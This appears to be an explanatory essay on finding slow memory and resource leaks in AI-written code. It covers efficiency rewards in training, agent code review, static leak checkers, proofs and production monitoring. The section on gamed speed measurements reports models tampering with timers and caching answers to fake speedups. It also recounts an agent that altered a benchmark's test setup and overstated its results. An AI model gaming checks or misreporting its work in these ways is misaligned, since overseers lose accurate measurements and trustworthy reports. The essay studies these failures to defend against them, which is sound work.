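Another option is to measure resource use and include it in the reward. Du and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, to repeatedly revise solutions to programming problems. They added rewards for format, correctness, and reducing running time, peak memory or memory use summed over the run. Over successive revisions, the share of problems the model solved rose from 47% to 62%, and its solutions beat 45% of human ones on the combined time and memory measure, up from 31%.

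The training also made both very fast and very slow programs more common. Among correct programs, the share faster than every human solution rose from about 2% in the original model to 13%, and the share slower than every human solution rose from about 1% to 12%. The share using more memory than every human solution rose from about 1% to 17%.

Jing and colleagues capped the reward for a failing program at 0.10 and gave every correct one at least 0.15, so that a wrong program could never score higher than a correct one. A correct program's reward depends mostly on how much of the gap in running time between a simple solution and an expert's it closes. If the simple solution takes 10 seconds, the expert's 2 and the model's 4, the model's program closes 6 of the 8 seconds and receives 0.75, plus a bonus of 0.16 for beating the simple solution.

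| Reward used in training | Correct | Correct and faster than the simple solution |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.1% | 8.2% |
| Correctness only | 50.0% | 31.7% |
| Running time only | 37.9% | 31.7% |
| Combined | 54.6% | 46.4% |

Little of the speed gain carried over to a different benchmark. On problems that both models solved, the trained model's programs were 3.9% faster on average than the original's. The researchers trained each version with a single random seed, so luck may explain some of the differences in the table.

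Chambon and colleagues investigated why simply adding running time to the reward tends to disappoint. One reason is that the original tests for their contest problems took an average of 0.088 seconds, so small disturbances on the machine could affect which program looked faster. They wrote tests with larger inputs and timed programs on separate, isolated machines. They then tried several ways of combining speed with correctness. The table gives the results for a model with 7 billion parameters.

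| Reward | Correct | Correct and in the fastest half of human solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, original tests | 43.5% | 18.0% |
| Correctness, with larger tests added | 46.9% | 20.6% |
| More for faster programs, if correct | 43.1% | 21.7% |
| Separate credit for speed and correctness | 35.8% | 25.4% |
| Credit only if both correct and fast | 46.2% | 31.3% |
| Speed only | 0% | 0% |

Rewarding speed separately let fast but wrong programs still earn some reward, and correctness fell. Requiring both speed and correctness made the programs much faster with almost no loss of correctness. The same reward also worked on a 32-billion-parameter model, where the share of programs in the fastest half rose from 30.7% to 50.4% and correctness barely changed. The choice of algorithm may matter too. *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* (2025) found that correctness declined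 late in training with GRPO but held up better with RLOO, a related algorithm.

These studies trained models to handle scale, not long running times. The programs read an input, print an answer and exit, so even a reward for low memory use would miss a leak of 1 KB per request.

A reward for speed could even encourage leaks, because releasing resources takes time. Suppose all eight versions of the web service pass, seven leak, and the clean one is 1% slower because it cleans up. If the leaky versions earn 1 and the clean one earns 0.99, the leaky versions get an advantage of +0.38 and the clean one gets

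−0.00875 / 0.00331 ≈ −2.65.

The result would be the same if the clean version were 50% slower, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the difference. Chambon and colleagues omit that division, partly to keep random timing fluctuations from having an outsized effect.

### How models have gamed speed measurements

A model can also earn a reward for speed by exploiting how the grader measures it. Most documented cases involve kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. *CUDA-L1* (2025) reports that 82 of 250 kernels from its training process ran work where the timer did not monitor it, which produced an apparent average speed-up of 18 times. The researchers fixed this by making the timer wait for all the work to finish.

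*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports that checks flagged 589 kernels, or 14.5% of those that agents submitted. The most common trick was to compute at lower precision than the task required. Other kernels replaced the timing function, hid work from the timer, or saved an answer during the correctness check and returned it during the timed run. The benchmark now checks kernels as they run and also has an AI review their code.

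Group-normalized rewards can make such tricks spread quickly. If seven of eight kernels fail and the eighth passes by cheating, the cheating kernel gets an advantage of +2.65, compared with +1 for each honest success in a group where half pass. *Kevin* (2025) describes this problem in a model trained to write kernels. When the model was too weak to solve a task, it often called the reference solution, and those kernels were likely to be the only ones rewarded. The researchers switched to a stronger model and gave no reward to any kernel that relied on the original library's functions.

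Later benchmarks build in more protection. *CANN Bench* (2026) rejects a run if the timing tools are no longer trustworthy. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) puts each kernel into the full software that would use it in practice and times the whole system from a separate process that the kernel can't reach.

Timing can mislead even without tampering. Kadam tested 22 techniques for making AI-written code more efficient. All reduced running time on one benchmark, but only nine improved a score based on the number of processor instructions, which varies far less between runs.

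### A month of optimizing against one benchmark

The same pressure exists when an agent repeatedly edits one program to raise its score, even though nobody is training the model. Luu's *The benchmarkpocalypse* describes an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol that spent a month building a regex engine, which searches text for patterns. The agent worked to raise its score on rebar, a large public benchmark suite, with little supervision but with instructions not to overfit to it. It reported that its engine was 1.4 times as fast as the widely used Rust regex library.

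Luu then tried the engine on a search tool's benchmarks, which the agent had not optimized for. It was 10 times slower than the Rust library, and some searches took too long to finish. After Luu told the agent that its work would also be judged on a hidden benchmark, the engine was 2.4 times slower than the library on the search tool's benchmarks.

The original result was also wrong. The agent had changed how the rebar tests ran, and once Luu corrected this, the engine was 1.5 times slower than the Rust library on rebar itself. In a later round, Luu found a shortcut that returned the number of matches without reading the text. Both problems made the engine look faster than it was, because an unsupervised loop keeps whatever raises the score, including mistakes in the measurement. Luu wrote the account quickly and warns that other figures in it may be wrong.

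*SpecBench* (2026) turns this into a general test by counting a change as reward hacking if it improves a public score but not a private one. That would catch the regex engine. It might miss a cache that grows without limit, because it can speed up both benchmarks if they repeat the same requests for a few seconds. To expose slow defects, the private benchmark has to run longer as well as use different inputs.

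### A reward that arrives two days late

Training against leaks by running every program for two days and rewarding those that stay healthy would be impractical. In the training runs that Chambon and colleagues describe, the smaller model went through 10,000 updates in about a day, or one every 8.6 seconds. Each update used about 48 programs, for a total of about 480,000. Running each program for two days would take about 960,000 machine-days, and if every update had to wait for its results, training would last about 55 years.

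Training could continue while the programs ran, but each reward would then apply to code written by a much older version of the model. Chambon and colleagues discard samples that are more than 30 updates old, and at their pace 30 updates take just over four minutes. A reward that required running a program for two days would arrive about 20,000 updates late, after training had ended.

A slower kind of training could use such rewards. Developers could collect thousands of programs, run them all for two days, train on the results and repeat. Ten rounds would add only 20 days of waiting, but the model would get feedback on its new code much less often. Du and colleagues found that training on fixed pairs of better and worse programs stopped helping sooner than GRPO did, though fresh pairs in every round might narrow the gap.

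Late rewards are also hard to attribute to specific lines of code. In the runs by Chambon and colleagues, a model produced about 10,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt, including its reasoning, and a single reward covered them all. If a service runs out of memory after 22 hours, that reward doesn't identify the line that caused the failure. With enough samples, training can still link a certain line to failures, but samples are scarce when each test takes two days.

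Some researchers are working on a related problem, in which an agent takes many steps before anyone tests its code. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) compares different continuations from the same starting point, so that what they share can't explain the difference in quality. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) scores an agent's work in progress against criteria for the task, such as which functions it should change. These methods could give feedback before the agent finishes writing, but they don't make a leak show up sooner once the program is running.

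### Memory growth as an early signal

A practical reward needs a short measurement that predicts how the program would behave over a long run. One candidate is memory growth per thousand requests. A service that leaks 1 KB per request grows by about 1 MB every thousand requests, or every 20 seconds at 50 requests a second. The grader could ignore the first few thousand requests to avoid penalizing a healthy program for filling its caches at the start.

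The results on speed suggest making this measurement a condition for the reward rather than a bonus. Suppose a program earns 1 only if it passes the tests and its memory grows by less than 100 KB per thousand requests. In the original group of eight, the three leaky programs would earn 0 along with the four failures. The clean program would get an advantage of +2.65, and the other seven would each get −0.38.

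This works only if the group contains a clean program. If all the passing programs leak, every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing from that task. Chambon and colleagues found that at the start of training, 40% to 50% of groups could give no signal under their strict speed rewards. Smaller rewards for partial success, like those Jing and colleagues used, would help, as long as a leaky program that passes still earns less than a clean one.

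The measurement would catch a steady leak in code that runs on every request, but it would miss the same defects as other short tests, such as growth that depends on elapsed time and leaks whose triggers the grader's designers had not anticipated.

Models would probably find ways around a check on memory use as well. A program could keep its memory use flat by moving data to disk or into a second process. It could also restart itself every few hundred requests, which might be a reasonable workaround or might interrupt users. As with timing, the grader should measure from outside the program and count disk space, open files and any processes the program starts.

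Static analysis tools offer a signal that is easier to obtain. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) compares five rewards, including one based on static analysis, and *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025) found that adding an automated quality score did not reduce correctness. But a model can learn to satisfy the tool instead of writing better code. When Kadam had models revise their code in response to an analysis tool, the tool's count of maintainability issues fell by more than 60%, but a model judge rated the code lower.

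Developers can check whether a short measurement still predicts long-term behavior by running a small sample of programs for much longer. For example, they could run one in a thousand of the 480,000 programs for two days on 480 machines. If many programs whose memory use stayed flat over a few thousand requests still degraded by the second day, the developers would know that the model had learned to pass the measurement without fixing the underlying problem.

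## Finding the defect by reading the code: review and static analysis

A short measurement of memory growth misses a leak that nobody thought to trigger in a test. Reading the code can reveal the leak, because the faulty branch is in the source whether or not a test runs it. But a leak is hard to see in a proposed change. In the example below, the lines marked with a plus sign are the whole change.

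```
  def monthly_report(month):
      session = open_session()
      rows = session.sales(month)
+     if not rows:
+         return "No sales"
      text = format_table(rows)
      session.close()
      return text
```

Suppose `open_session`, defined in another file, takes one of the service's 20 database connections, and `close` releases it. The new lines return before `close` runs, so every request for a month without sales leaks a connection. After 20 such requests, none are left and every later request waits. If one request in 10,000 is for a month without sales, the connections run out after about 200,000 requests, or 67 minutes at 50 requests a second.

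The new code is missing a call to `close`. Both new lines are correct in themselves, so a reviewer would have to know what `open_session` does to realize that the call was needed. A test for an empty month would pass, because "No sales" is the right answer. The function also had an older leak, since `close` doesn't run if `format_table` raises an error.

Leaks in real software look much like this. *Finding Memory Leaks in C/C++ Programs via Neuro-Symbolic Augmented Static Analysis* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes one in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A function builds a tree of certificate policies. One branch frees an empty tree before returning, but another returns without freeing it. The researchers fuzzed OpenSSL for 24 hours, with 9.8 billion test cases, and did not trigger the leak. In FreeRDP, a remote desktop program, a function copies a certificate by calling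 code in another file. If the next step fails, the program jumps to an exit that never frees the copy.

### Who reviews agents' code

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had opened in popular GitHub projects. It found no recorded review for 61.4%, reviews only by AI for 22.7%, and some human participation in 15.9%. The share without human review is therefore 84%, though at least one later paper gives it as 61.4%. Review rates differ widely between agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found review records for 5.4% of Codex's pull requests and 51.2% of Copilot's.

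These figures understate human review, because a maintainer may read a change and merge it without leaving a comment. In projects with both kinds of pull request, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of human ones, so the figures don't show that people neglect AI-written code in particular. But about a quarter of the comments people left on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, compared with under 2% on human ones.

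*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that over half of agents' merged pull requests had no human review in mid-2025, but that by early 2026 the share had fallen close to that for human-written pull requests, about 14%. Often the only reviewer was the developer who had started the agent. Agents' code gets more or less independent review than human code depending on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

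### What reviewers notice

Few review comments concern resource use. Haider and Zimmermann (2026), in *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, used a language model to sort 19,007 comments on agents' pull requests by theme. Performance, which included memory use, accounted for nearly 1% of comments, compared with 10.3% for styling and formatting. Some comments about leaks may fall under other categories, such as reliability.

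Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) sorted 340 human comments by hand in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* One category covered the handling and release of memory, files and databases. Less active contributors wrote half of the sample, and none of their comments fell into that category. With no cases in 170 comments, the true share could still be almost 2%, so the finding is consistent with the other result. Neither study shows how many leaks there were to find.

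Reviewers also rarely look far beyond the change. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) found that only 6.5% of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests pointed to existing code outside the change. A reviewer of `monthly_report` would learn from such code that a session holds a database connection.

Common review advice may not help much with leaks. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* describes a ten-minute review in which the reviewer spends three minutes tracing the most important logic change from input to output. This is a sensible way to find wrong logic, but a reviewer who traced a month with sales through `monthly_report` would see the session open and close correctly and could miss the leak.

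People can find slow code by reading when they look for it. Qi and colleagues cite a study by Nistor and colleagues (2013) in which developers discovered performance bugs by reading code far more often than by profiling. AI reviewers can find leaks this way too. storaged (2026), a project that maintains Linux storage software, had a language model review two of its programs. Of the 235 issues reported, the largest group (41) was improper resource handling, mostly memory leaks.

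### How often merged code needs fixing

If review missed more faults in agents' code than in human code, the agents' code should need more repairs later. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) tested this on pull requests merged in the first half of 2025. They searched for changes that fixed the original pull request within 30 days of it. They then compared a language model's judgments with those of human annotators and used the model to check each candidate fix.

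They found such a fix for 3.68% of agents' pull requests and 2.34% of human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). This is better evidence than most that AI-written code has more bugs, though agents and people may have worked on different tasks, and the agents studied are now old.

The study is weak evidence about slow defects, because a leak that takes two months to cause trouble would fall outside its 30 days. The researchers also counted a fix only if it edited one of the same files, so they would have missed a leak fixed in a different file.

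Some faults stay in the code even though a tool could find them. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues (2026), who found that 22.7% of the static-analysis issues introduced by agents were still present in the projects' latest versions.

### How much AI reviewers catch

Recall and precision describe a reviewer's accuracy. Recall is the share of real bugs that it reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are real bugs. A reviewer that flagged every line would have perfect recall but be useless, because its precision would be very low.

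*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) measures recall on 1,800 review tasks built from bugs that people confirmed and fixed. Counting only its top five comments, the best AI reviewer, running Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs people had found before merging and 64.2% of those they found afterward. Defects that take a long time to surface probably belong mostly to the second group. A leak nobody has noticed can't be in the benchmark, so recall on these slow defects could be lower still.

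Encouraging the reviewer to explore improved its performance by 5.8% and raised the cost by a tenth. Using several agents improved it by 4.7% but cost more than five times as much. Exploration should help with leaks in particular, because the code that acquires the resource is often in another file.

False alarms are a bigger problem in *OpenCodeReview* (2026), which reports both numbers on another benchmark, AACR-Bench.

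| Reviewer | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeReview | 12–20% | 25–38% |
| Claude Code (Claude 4.6 Opus or Qwen3.7-Max) | 23–29% | 7–8% |
| Claude Code (Claude 4.8 Opus) | 13% | 16% |
| Codex | 5% | 28% |

At a precision of 7.5%, a person has to check about 13 comments to find one that matches a listed issue. Some of the other 12 may be real problems missing from the list. Recall is much lower here than on the first benchmark, perhaps because the list includes minor issues as well as confirmed bugs.

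OpenAI deliberately gave up some recall when it trained its Codex reviewer, because people stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give the value of reporting a possible bug as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a suspected leak has a 20% chance of being real and takes half an hour to check, and a false alarm costs another quarter of an hour in lost trust. Reporting it is worthwhile if catching a real leak saves more than

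(0.5 + 0.8 × 0.25) / 0.2 = 3.5 hours.

Tracing a leak in a running service can easily take longer than checking a warning about one, so a reviewer tuned to report only near-certain bugs would leave out some leak warnings that are worth checking. Teams can change the reviewer's instructions so that it reports more of them.

*VIBEPASS* (Bansal, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can find hidden faults in nearly correct code. It gave 12 models 173 AI-written solutions to programming problems, each of which passed between 10% and 90% of the official tests. On average, the models correctly judged 71.4% of the programs, and for 49.9% they both recognized the fault and wrote a test that exposed it. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 75.1%.

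The hard part was working out which input would trigger the fault. When told that a program was faulty, models wrote a valid test input 86.4% of the time, but the input made the program fail only 63.8% of the time. For a leak, the reviewer would also have to work out how many times to repeat the input and what to measure. VIBEPASS doesn't test these steps, because all its faults produce wrong answers.

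The VIBEPASS scores also appear to cover only faulty programs, so a model that called every program faulty would do well on the judging step. That matters because *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often reject correct code, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse.

None of these benchmarks measures how many planted leaks a reviewer finds in otherwise working programs. The 41 resource problems in the Linux storage programs show that AI reviewers can catch leaks, but they don't show what share of leaks the reviewers catch.

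### Does a model miss its own mistakes?

A model that forgets to release a resource when writing code might overlook the same omission when reviewing it. OpenAI's data offer some support for this. The same underlying model writes and reviews Codex's code, and Trębacz and colleagues found that its recall on known bugs was consistently lower for Codex-written code than for human-written code. Its recall also fell faster on Codex-written code when it had less time to think. Authors changed their code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% on human-written ones.

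Another possible explanation is that Codex fixes its obvious bugs before it submits the code, leaving only the difficult ones. OpenAI considers the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code. But the recall test used only bugs that someone had already identified, so it would leave out any that the author and every reviewer had missed. Having a different model review the same code would help show whether the problem is a shared blind spot.

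Adding reviewers does not help much if they make the same mistakes. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes how more than 80 agents, some of them assigned to argue against the finding, unanimously endorsed a security flaw in OpenSSL that did not exist. A single experiment then exposed the error. If each agent had been wrong half the time, independently of the others, all 80 would have been wrong together about once in 10^24 cases. They may have shared misleading evidence rather than a blind spot from training. Either way, reviewers could all miss a leak for the same reason.

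### Following a resource along every path

A static leak checker does mechanically what a careful reviewer of `monthly_report` should do. It starts with a list of calls that acquire resources and calls that release them. It then maps the possible paths through each function and tracks three facts along each one: whether the program has acquired the resource, whether it has released it, and whether it has handed it on to other code, for example by returning it to the caller. The checker reports a leak if some path can reach an exit where

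acquired AND NOT released AND NOT handed on.

| Path through `monthly_report` | Acquired | Released | Handed on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The month has sales | Yes | Yes | No | No leak |
| The month has no sales | Yes | No | No | Leak |
| `format_table` raises an error | Yes | No | No | Leak |

The checker can find an error without a test that triggers it, however rarely the faulty path runs, but it can still go wrong in several ways.

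If `open_session` is not on the checker's list of calls that acquire resources, the checker will not report a missing release. *Boosting Static Resource Leak Detection via LLM-based Resource-Oriented Intention Inference* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a leaked network client in an Android app that eight checkers missed for this reason.

Some checkers combine branches to save work. CodeQL's standard leak queries mostly check whether a release exists somewhere after the acquisition. In `monthly_report`, they could miss the leak in the early return because `close` is called at the end.

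**Impossible paths.** A function with 20 independent yes-or-no branches has 2^20 paths, or about a million. Some paths in real code can never run because they require two contradictory conditions to be true. A checker that doesn't detect the contradiction will raise a false alarm.

A checker has to identify which code is supposed to release a resource, and this can be unclear. AI reviewers also get it wrong. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) describes a false alarm that Claude Code raised because it missed that the calling function was responsible for a block of memory.

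**Unbounded state.** When a program saves an answer in a global dictionary, a leak checker assumes that other code may need the data later and stops tracking it. This assumption is usually correct, but it means the checker can miss the most common cause of aging that Santos and colleagues found in AI-written services. A tool could flag every collection that a program adds to but never removes from, though many of these are harmless because the program adds only a few items.

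### Letting a model complete the list

Programmers used to have to list each project's own acquire and release functions for a checker. Language models can now identify many of them from the code.

In 2023, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 read Java code and identify the lines that acquired a resource, released it, or checked whether it was still open. An ordinary program then used those answers to follow the paths through the code, looking for leaks. It found 59.3% of the 86 leaks in one collection and 62.5% of the 784 in another, with false alarm rates of 18.6% and 19.5%.

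MemHint, the newer system from Huang and colleagues, applies the idea to whole programs in C and C++. Gemini 3 Flash labels each function as allocating memory, freeing it, or doing neither. Because the model can make mistakes, a constraint solver called Z3 checks that each claimed operation can happen on some path. MemHint then gives the labels to CodeQL and another checker, Infer. It uses Z3 again to discard warnings about impossible paths, and a stronger model reviews the rest.

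Huang and colleagues ran it on seven programs totaling 3.4 million lines of code. The solver rejected almost two-thirds of the model's 14,679 labels. The process found 52 leaks at about $1.70 each, and maintainers confirmed or fixed 49 of them. On their own, CodeQL found 19 of these leaks and Infer found 3. CodeQL with improved path-following but without the labels still found only 19, so most of the gain came from knowing which functions acquire and release memory.

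These programs include OpenSSL and curl, which many people have read and tested over decades, so human review had also missed these leaks. MemHint's recall can't be calculated from the 52 leaks, because nobody knows how many remain.

This kind of tool lets people oversee much more code than they can read. They can check a few dozen warnings, each with a path from acquisition to exit, instead of reading 3.4 million lines. Models can also speed up the checking. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), a study of industrial code, models' explanations cut the time per warning from about 10 minutes to 3, which would save nearly 120 hours over 1,000 warnings.

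### Why Rust programs can still leak

Rust builds some of this checking into the language through its ownership rules and automatic cleanup. If a Rust version of `monthly_report` used a session that closed itself when it went out of scope, the early return would be harmless.

Rust's rules prevent a program from using memory after freeing it or freeing it twice, but they don't guarantee that it frees everything. The language's designers treat a leak as safe because leaked memory can't corrupt other data. The standard library has a function, `forget`, that discards a value without running its cleanup.

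A program can also leak by accident. Rust offers a type for sharing a value between several parts of a program, which counts the references to the value and frees it when the count reaches zero. Suppose objects A and B each hold a counted reference to the other, and the program holds one to each, so both counts are 2. When the program drops its own references, both counts fall to 1 and stay there, so Rust never frees either object. Programmers can avoid this by making one of the references between A and B "weak", which leaves it out of the count, but the compiler doesn't require them to.

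Ownership rules do even less to prevent unbounded state. If a global table owns its entries and lasts as long as the program, the rules require keeping every entry. The AI-written Rust credit card service kept every entry in such a table.

### What a proof can establish

No finite test can show that memory will stay bounded forever, but a proof sometimes can. Suppose a cache is meant to hold at most 1,000 entries. The proof has two steps:

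1. The cache starts empty, so it begins within the limit.
2. If it is within the limit before a request, it is still within the limit afterward, because the program removes an entry before adding one to a full cache.

The cache therefore never exceeds 1,000 entries, however many requests the program handles. If every entry takes up at most 1 KB, the entries never need more than about 1 MB. Without a limit on entry size, as may have happened with Claude Code's cache of parsed data, the proof doesn't limit how much memory the cache uses.

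Software can check every step of such a proof, so a person needs to read only the final claim and its assumptions, which may be much shorter than the code.

Attempting a proof can also reveal a fault that nobody suspected, without a long test. Suppose an engineer tried to prove that a signed 32-bit counter, like the one the Boeing 787 probably used, never overflows. The second step would fail, because adding 1 to the largest value exceeds the limit. To complete the proof, the engineer would have to use a larger counter or assume that someone restarts the system within 248 days.

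Finding a proof that a program's memory use is bounded is harder than checking one. No automatic method can decide for every program whether such a bound exists, so a person or an AI model often has to supply the key facts, such as the limit of 1,000 entries. The bound also has to be small enough to fit in the server's memory.

A proof also covers only what is in its model. A proof about the objects a program creates may leave out memory fragmentation or the memory the garbage collector itself uses. If Anthropic had proved that Claude Code's source never leaks, the proof would have had to assume that the libraries it calls don't leak. The reported leak in the Mac's text-matching library would have made that assumption false, and memory use would have grown even though the proof was valid.

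## Profiling and monitoring the running program

A running program's memory use, unlike a proof, reflects everything the program does, including leaks in libraries the team didn't write. Measuring memory use can show that something is growing but not what, so programmers often compare two heap snapshots to find the cause.

### Comparing heap snapshots

In the version of the web service that saves every answer in a global dictionary, a programmer who knows only that memory use is rising could find the cause in six steps:

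1. Warm up the service with 5,000 requests, so that it loads its libraries and fills its ordinary caches.
2. Force a garbage collection and take a snapshot, which lists every object in the heap with its size and its references to other objects.
3. Send another 1,013 requests. An unusual number is easy to recognize later.
4. Wait for the requests to finish and force another garbage collection. Otherwise the next snapshot could include objects that the program has dropped but the collector has not yet freed.
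5. Take a second snapshot and compare the number of objects of each type.
6. Pick one of the new objects and follow the references to it backward until they reach a root.

The comparison might look like this:

| Type of object | First snapshot | Second snapshot | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved answer | 5,000 | 6,013 | +1,013 |
| Text buffer | 812 | 797 | −15 |
| Page template | 40 | 40 | 0 |

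The number of saved answers grew by exactly the number of requests, so each request leaves one behind. The references to any saved answer lead back through the dictionary to a global variable, so the dictionary needs a limit.

Sorting a snapshot by each object's own size can make the dictionary causing the problem easy to miss, because it takes up much less memory than the answers it refers to. Profiling tools therefore also report an object's retained size, which is how much memory the collector could free if that object were removed. The dictionary's retained size is about 6 MB.

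A heap snapshot covers only the memory that the garbage collector manages, so it would have shown little of the WebAssembly memory that Claude Code leaked. If the heap stays level while the operating system shows the program's total memory use growing, the cause is probably compiled code or fragmented memory.

### How long a trend takes to show

Before anyone takes a snapshot, someone has to notice that memory use is growing. How long that takes depends on how fast the program leaks and how much its memory use fluctuates.

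Take n memory readings y₁ to yₙ at times t₁ to tₙ, with an average time of t̄. The slope of the best-fit line is

slope = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)yᵢ / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)².

If each reading has independent noise with standard deviation s, the variance of the slope is s² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)². For readings at a regular interval d, the sum in the denominator is d²n(n² − 1)/12, so

standard error of the slope = (s / d) × √(12 / (n(n² − 1))).

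A leak of 4.4 MB an hour is about what the AI-written JavaScript image converter gained in the 2026 experiment. With noise of 50 MB and one reading a minute, the slope reaches three standard errors when

4.4 = 3 × 50 × 60 × √(12 / n³), so n ≈ 369 readings, or about six hours.

By then the leak has added only 27 MB, about half the noise in a single reading. At six hours, the chance of crossing the threshold is even, because the estimated slope is as likely to be below the true slope as above it. The chance rises to about 98% at 8.6 hours.

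| Situation | Time to reach three standard errors |
|---|---|
| As above | 6.1 hours |
| Leak ten times slower | 28.5 hours |
| Half as much noise | 3.9 hours |
| A reading every 15 seconds | 3.9 hours |
| Average of 100 servers | 1.3 hours |

The formula assumes that each reading's noise is independent, which is rarely true of memory use. Cotroneo and Cukic found a correlation of 0.99 between readings five seconds apart. If that correlation fades at a constant rate, it is still 0.89 after a minute. A correlation that high makes the variance of the slope about 17 times as large and increases the detection time from 6 hours to 16.

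More frequent readings would not help much. With independent noise, a reading every five seconds would reveal the leak in 2.7 hours. With this correlation, it would still take about 16 hours, because the extra readings mostly repeat what the earlier ones showed. (The growth itself may account for some of the correlation, in which case 16 hours is too pessimistic.)

Even a clear trend may not be a leak. Imagine a cache that fills quickly at first and then more slowly, leveling off at 106 MB:

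memory = 106 × (1 − e^(−t/24)) MB, with t in hours.

| Hours | Leak of 4.4 MB an hour | Cache |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 26 MB | 23 MB |
| 24 | 106 MB | 67 MB |
| 72 | 317 MB | 101 MB |

After six hours, the two differ by 3 MB, too little to see through 50 MB of noise. Memory use on one of the language model servers that Cotroneo and Cukic tested behaved like the cache, rising for the first few hours and then almost leveling off. This server had the slowest long-term growth of the four vLLM set-ups, but not the smallest total growth over the 36 hours.

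Waiting three days would settle the question. A quicker test is to cut the cache's limit to a tenth and check whether the growth stops at about a tenth of the size, but this requires knowing which cache to suspect.

### Finding tiny regressions at Meta

A company with many servers can collect far more readings than a test machine can. *FBDetect* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that monitors about 800,000 series of measurements from hundreds of Meta's services. It can detect a code change that raises a service's processor use by 0.005 percentage points. About a tenth of the roughly 800 regressions a year on one platform are between 0.005 and 0.01 points, and together they would waste about 4,000 servers.

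The smallest change that FBDetect can reliably detect is proportional to

√(σ² / n),

where σ² is the variance of the readings and n is their number. FBDetect reduces the variance by measuring each function separately. Profilers on the servers regularly record which functions are running, and a function that appears in 8 of 100 records accounts for 8% of the processor time. A rise from 50% to 50.005% in a whole program is almost invisible. But if the extra work is in a function that normally uses 0.1%, that function's share has risen by a twentieth. In simulations, seeing such a change took readings from 50 million servers for whole programs, but only 50,000 for single functions.

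Most apparent regressions are false alarms. On Meta's platform for PHP code, FBDetect's detector for sudden changes flagged 3.96 million possible regressions in a month. About 99.7% came from temporary problems, such as server failures and traffic spikes, and went away by themselves. FBDetect then filtered out daily cycles, duplicates, and cases where programmers had only moved code between functions. It reported 217 regressions, so each of the tens of thousands of developers would have to investigate one about every four years.

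Developers gave a clear verdict on 70 of the 217 reports and judged 49 of those 70 real. FBDetect suggested causes for 75 of the 217, and its top three suggestions included the right code or configuration change in 71 of those cases. Developers found the cause of only six more by hand.

This is good evidence that a few people can monitor a huge amount of code for performance regressions, but weaker evidence about leaks. FBDetect has a second detector for gradual changes, which removes regular cycles and compares the level at the start of a period with the level at the end. For Meta's advertising services, it uses 25 days of data. But programmers must add their own instrumentation to measure memory function by function. Meta also deploys new PHP code every three hours. If each deployment restarts the program, a leak would raise average memory use by a fixed amount rather than produce a trend.

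Smaller companies can't match this sensitivity. For a billing service on 16 servers, FBDetect needs two weeks of history to detect a change of 0.5 points, which is a hundred times its best threshold.

Meta also tests changes before release. *Detecting Tiny Performance Regressions at Hyperscale* (Wang, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes ServiceLab, which replays recorded requests to the old and new versions of a service. ServiceLab can detect regressions as small as 0.01%, but some still reach users because the tests can't reproduce the full scale and complexity of the live system. A trial takes a little over an hour on average, which is too short to reveal most slow leaks.

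Developers may also fail to act on problems that monitoring detects. Meta recorded four performance incidents on its PHP platform in 2023. FBDetect had caught two of them, but developers did not act in time.

### Leaked goroutines

A monitoring tool can detect one kind of leak without relying on trends. Go programs often divide their work among thousands of goroutines, small tasks that run at the same time and pass messages through channels. If a goroutine waits for a message that will never come, it leaks, along with all the memory it refers to.

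*Goroutine Leak Profiles* (Saioc, 2026) describes a program that starts ten goroutines, each of which processes one item and sends the result back over a channel. The channel has no room to store messages, so each goroutine waits until the main function takes its result. If one item causes an error, the main function returns immediately, and any goroutines that have not yet delivered their results wait forever. Like the leak in `monthly_report`, this one comes from an early return that skips a necessary step.

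*Unveiling and Vanquishing Goroutine Leaks in Enterprise Microservices* (Saioc, Shirchenko and Chabbi, 2023) describes two tools that Uber was using in 2023 to find goroutine leaks. One checks for leftover goroutines after each unit test and found 857 existing leaks. The other looks for suspicious numbers of blocked goroutines in live services and found 24. Fixing leaks in live services cut memory use by a factor of up to 9.2. As the first tool's results show, an existing test suite can reveal many leaks once someone adds a check for leftover resources.

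A busy service may have many blocked goroutines for good reasons, so counting them causes false alarms. A newer method uses the garbage collector to find goroutines that can never continue. The collector normally treats every goroutine as a root. The new method changes the procedure:

1. Start with only the goroutines that are not blocked.
2. Mark everything they can reach by following references.
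3. If a blocked goroutine is waiting on a channel that the collector has marked, add that goroutine to the roots, because something might still wake it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there is nothing left to add.

Any goroutine left over has leaked, because it is waiting on a channel unreachable from any goroutine that could still run. One leaked goroutine proves the fault, even if the program's memory use is noisy.

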